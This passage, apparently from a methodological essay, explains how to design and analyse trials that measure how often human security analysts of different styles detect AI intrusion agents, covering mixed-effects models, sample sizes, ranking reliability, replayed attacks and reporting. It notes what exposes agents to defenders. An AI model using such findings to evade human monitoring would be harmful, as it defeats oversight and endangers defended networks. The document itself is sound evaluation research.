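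Blinding defenders to the agent's identity may not fully work, because agents built on different models can behave recognisably. After each session, the organisers can ask the defender whether she has met this opponent before and compare her guesses with chance. The referee who decides when a detection occurred should not know the defender's style. Recording what exposed the agent also helps. Balassone and colleagues, for example, noted whether a known attack signature, a login anomaly or a network scan had given each persona away. If network-focused analysts catch agent A more often, but mainly through host records, the trace-overlap model has the wrong explanation.

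A mixed team is a third kind of defender, because its results can differ from the average of its members' results. In the trace-overlap example, the mixed pair detects each agent more often than either analyst does alone. The researchers should compare mixed pairs with pairs of each single style, so that all teams are the same size, and count each pair as one defender. Eight pairs of each of the three kinds would take 48 people, because nobody should serve on two teams.

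### A model for the results

For yes-or-no detection, statisticians usually work with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A detection rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a rate of 81% has log-odds of about 1.5. The model for the trial is

log-odds of detection = baseline + agent + style + agent × style + defender + defender × agent

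| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Agent | How easy the agent is to detect on average |
| Style | How often defenders of that style detect agents on average |
| Agent × style | The style-by-attacker interaction |
| Defender | One person's ability compared with others of her style |
| Defender × agent | One person's particular success or failure against one agent |

This is a mixed-effects model. The terms for agent, style and their interaction are fixed effects, because the researchers want a value for each of these agents and styles. The two terms that involve individual defenders are random effects, because the defenders in the trial represent many others who could have taken part and the researchers want to know how widely defenders vary. Luck in a single run needs no term, because the model gives a probability and each run is one draw from it. To score time to detection instead,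 the researchers can use the same terms in a model that treats the detection time of an undetected run as longer than the trial.

In the trace-overlap example, A's log-odds are 1.75 higher than B's for the network-focused analyst and 1.20 lower for the host-focused analyst. The interaction is the difference between these two gaps, 2.94.

Such models need a lot of data. *Mixed Effects Models are Sometimes Terrible* (2017) cites simulations by Moineddin, Matheson and Glazier in which a simple version for yes-or-no results gave reliable estimates only with at least 50 groups of 50 observations. Here that would mean 50 defenders with 50 runs each. One remedy is a Bayesian model, which Hardy, Azam and colleagues used in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) to analyse incomplete tables of AI agents' results. Their model included mild starting assumptions about how large each kind of variation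 is likely to be, which stops sparse data from producing wild estimates. A simpler check is to reduce each defender's results to one number.

### Why extra runs can't replace defenders

Suppose a trial has three analysts of each style, and each analyst meets each agent eight times. That gives 96 runs, or 24 for each combination of agent and style. If one of the network-focused analysts used to run mail servers and catches A every time because of how it handles email, all eight of her runs against A will reflect that experience. With only two other analysts in her group, her advantage will look like an effect of style. Giving her eighty runs wouldn't fix this, because the extra runs would only measure her advantage more precisely.

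The researchers therefore have to test whether the gap between A and B differs more between the two styles than it does among analysts of the same style. Comparing the difference between styles with the variation between runs understates the uncertainty. Suppose style has no effect, the variance from luck in one run is 2, and the variance from a defender's particular success against one agent is 1. In this trial, the true standard error of the interaction is 1.29, but an analysis that treats all 96 runs as independent would estimate it at about 0.67. That analysis would produce a false positive in about 30% of such trials, instead of the intended 5%. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect while optimizing power* found false positive rates of about 20% to 50% in simulated experiments analyzed with the same mistake. In simulated therapy trials, *Orthogonal Factorial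 Designs for Trials of Therapist‐Delivered Interventions* found that variation of this kind also makes researchers more likely to miss a real effect.

To avoid the mistake, the researchers can subtract each defender's detection rate against B from her rate against A, and compare these gaps between the styles. They then shuffle the style labels among the defenders and count how often the difference between styles is at least as large as the real one. Six defenders can be split into two labelled groups of three in 20 ways. Even if the real grouping gives the largest difference, swapping the two labels gives one just as large, so the p-value can't fall below 2/20, or 10%. A trial with three defenders of each style therefore can't give a significant result by this test, however many runs it includes. With four of each, the lowest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 3%.

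### How many runs a trial needs

Researchers can also measure the interaction in percentage points, by subtracting the host-focused analyst's gap between A and B from the network-focused analyst's. In the example, this contrast is

(0.81 − 0.43) − (0.47 − 0.74) = 0.66

using unrounded rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false positive, the number of independent runs needed in each of the four cells is

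n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Σ p(1 − p) / contrast²

where the sum runs over the four detection rates p. This gives 7.85 × 0.836 / 0.432 = 15.2, so 16 runs per cell, or 64 in all. The same calculation on the log-odds scale gives 19 per cell. Halving the contrast to 0.33 quadruples the requirement, to about 61 per cell. Rosso and colleagues' two alert settings differed by only 0.19 on this measure, so confirming that interaction would take about 190 groups of students in each setting.

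Runs in a cell are independent only if each has a different defender. When defenders repeat, each further run adds less information. The table shows how many defenders would give the equivalent of 16 independent runs per cell if a third of the variance within a cell came from some defenders doing particularly well or badly against that agent. *Power contours* (2019) describes how to include the cost of recruiting people by expressing it as a number of trials. The last column does this, assuming that measuring one defender's style takes 16 sessions and that each session costs as much as a run.

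| Runs per defender against each agent | Defenders of each style | Runs in all | Total cost, in runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 64 | 576 |
| 2 | 11 | 88 | 440 |
| 4 | 8 | 128 | 384 |
| 8 | 7 | 224 | 448 |

The plan with the fewest attack runs costs the most overall, because it requires sorting 32 people by style. Four runs against each agent is the best compromise. However many runs are added, the trial still needs at least six defenders of each style.

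These formulas are approximations that work less well with so few people. *Precise Asymptotics for Linear Mixed Models with Crossed Random Effects* (2024) derives a sample-size formula for interactions in related models, and its simulations gave power between 0.88 and 0.90 against a target of 0.9. That formula applies to continuous scores. For yes-or-no detection, the safest course is to simulate the planned trial a few thousand times and count how often the analysis finds the effect.

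Finding the defenders may be harder than paying for the runs. Bridges and colleagues invited analysts from five Navy SOCs, and 21 people from four of them took part. The researchers completed 62 of the 144 possible pairings of person and product, plus six tests without a product. Only three senior analysts worked with all six products, and the researchers could not collect timings for them. The study took more than 200 hours, or about three hours per test. At that rate, the 384 sessions in the table's cheapest plan would take more than 1,100 hours.

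### How reliable the ranking is

A trial can detect an interaction and still rank the agents poorly. The reliability of a ranking is the share of the variation in the agents' average scores that comes from lasting differences between the agents. If D defenders meet each agent r times, it is

reliability = V(agent) / [V(agent) + V(agent × defender)/D + V(run)/(D × r)]

where V is the variance from each source. Take invented variances of 1 for agents, 1 for agent by defender, and 2 for luck in one run.

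| Defenders | Runs each against an agent | Trials per agent | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 24 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 8 | 24 | 0.71 |
| 3 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.75 |

Twelve defenders who each face every agent once rank the agents more reliably than three defenders could with any number of trials. For yes-or-no detection on the log-odds scale, the variance from chance is fixed at π²/3, or 3.29, and the two plans with 24 trials would have reliabilities of 0.82 and 0.68.

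Hardy and colleagues found the same kind of ceiling in real results from benchmarks on which several AI models had each run in more than one harness. On nine of these benchmarks, rankings of model-harness combinations had a reliability of at least 0.935, but the reliability of rankings of the models themselves ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. Adding an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, and on one web-browsing benchmark only from 0.148 to 0.153. Defenders affect an intrusion trial in much the same way, so a ranking from a trial with three defenders may be very reliable for those three but have little reliability for any others.

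A better allocation can save money. In the same study, running all nine benchmarks in full cost more than $47,000. Running about 14 tasks from each would cost $8,144 and give a projected reliability of about 0.71.

The number of agents also matters, because a handful gives only a rough estimate of how much agents vary. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated the reliability of a safety ranking of five models at 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88, so the ranking could be anywhere from worthless to very good. A trial of four or five attack agents would probably give an interval about as wide.

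If style matters, the agent-by-defender variance in the formula comes from both differences between styles and differences between people of the same style. A panel that happens to be mostly host-focused will then give a stable ranking that favours the agents host-focused analysts miss. The researchers should calculate reliability for each style as well as for the whole panel.

### Live runs and replayed attacks

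An AI attack agent attacks differently each time, and the defenders' choices change the conditions it faces. Even a program defending the same scenario repeatedly got widely different scores because of its own random choices. In a live trial, researchers can't tell whether a defender did badly because they were slow or because the agent happened to attack well in that run.

Researchers can show every defender the same evidence by recording one attack and replaying it at the original pace through each defender's monitoring software. SAIBERSOC stores pieces of recorded attack traffic, changes the addresses to fit the local network, and mixes the result with ordinary traffic. It also has a record of which machines the attack involved, so it can check the defenders' reports automatically.

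Rosso and colleagues replayed only network traffic, though their method can be extended to host logs. A trial of defender style needs both, because without host logs every analyst would have to be network-focused. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (2025) describes the kind of recording required, in which sensors captured people's keystrokes and commands as they attacked a business-like cyber range, along with system events, network traffic and the alerts they set off, all on a common timeline.

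A recorded attack can't respond to what a defender does, such as cutting off a machine, so replay can measure detection and time to detection but not whether anyone expelled the intruder or saved the data. It also hides differences between agents, because one that finds another way in after a setback looks the same as one that gives up. Replay may favour one style of defender. An analyst who likes to examine a suspicious machine directly can see only what the sensors recorded, whereas recorded traffic holds nearly everything a network-focused analyst would normally read.

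One recording also shows only one of the many attacks an agent could have made. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that psychologists should choose the items they show people by the same criteria they use to choose the people, and that they must often use more items. *Power contours* adds that a small set of items limits a study's power even with unlimited participants. Suppose recordings of the same agent differ with a variance of 1, in addition to the variances used above. Showing two recordings of each agent to 100 defenders then gives a reliability of 0.66 from 200 viewings per agent. Showing twelve recordings of each agent, each to a different pair of defenders, gives 0.83 from 24 viewings per agent.

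Replay avoids running the agents and the range again for every defender, and it lets defenders start whenever they are free. This would be useful in a trial like Bridges and colleagues', whose participants were spread over 18 hours of time zones. It is harder to reduce the time defenders spend. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to complete AISI's Zero Energy range, which is too long for one person to watch. SAIBERSOC can play a recording faster, but this also raises the number of connections per hour, and a hunter and an alert-driven responder may react to that in opposite ways.

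A sensible compromise is to compare styles mainly by replay, with a dozen or more recordings of each agent, and then run each agent live against fewer defenders. If the agents rank differently in the live runs than in the replays, their reactions to the defenders are one likely reason. Only the live runs would give results on expulsion and stolen data.

### Reporting a ranking

The same results can support different rankings. With the detection rates from the example, a lower rate means a stealthier agent.

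| What the researchers report | Agent A | Agent B | Stealthier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network-focused analysts | 81% | 43% | B |
| Host-focused analysts | 47% | 74% | A |
| Average, one analyst in four network-focused | 55% | 67% | A |
| Average, three analysts in five network-focused | 68% | 56% | B |
| The style that detects the agent least | 47% | 43% | B |

The full matrix, here the first two rows, is the most useful report because readers can work out the others from it. It also requires the most people, since every cell needs enough defenders. With eight pairs for each kind of team, a matrix that includes mixed teams takes 48 people, and a further style would take another 16.

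An average across styles needs less data than separate rates for each style, because every defender contributes to the same figure. It is enough for a company that knows who its analysts are. The company could recruit twelve of them, have each face every agent twice, and not measure style at all. The resulting ranking would be sound for that company but could mislead one with a different mix of styles. Researchers who publish an average should therefore always state the mix behind it, and should also publish the separate rates if they want others to use it.

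A developer deciding whether to release a model can't know which defenders will face it, and may prefer the result for the style that detects least. This is cautious, but chance tends to pull the lowest measured rate down. Suppose two styles each have a true detection rate of 50% against an agent, and each is tested in 16 independent runs. The lower of the two measured rates will average about 43%, and with more styles the lowest would average less. In the example, B leads A by four points on this measure, but with 16 runs each rate has a standard error of about 12 points. A trial of that size could show that style matters without showing which agent has the better worst case.

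A single ratio can measure how far a ranking depends on the defenders. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) uses one for a similar problem, in which the order of an AI model's preferences changes with the questionnaire. It divides the variation due to the pairing of model and questionnaire by the sum of that variation and the variation due to the model alone. For attack agents, the equivalent is the agent-by-style variation divided by the sum of the agent-by-style variation and the agent variation. This ratio is about 0.98 in the example, so readers can learn almost nothing about either agent from the averages. If it were near zero, one ranking would hold for every style.

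Hardy and colleagues recommend stating what a ranking is meant to rank. For an intrusion trial, that means naming the model, its harness and its settings, the number of defenders of each style, and whether the attacks were live or replayed. Another team can check the claim "Eight network-focused analysts detected B less often than A, and eight host-focused analysts detected A less often than B", whereas "B is stealthier than A" is too broad. The researchers should also publish the mix of styles they will use for any average before they see the results. Otherwise, with rates like these, they could make either agent the winner by changing the weights.
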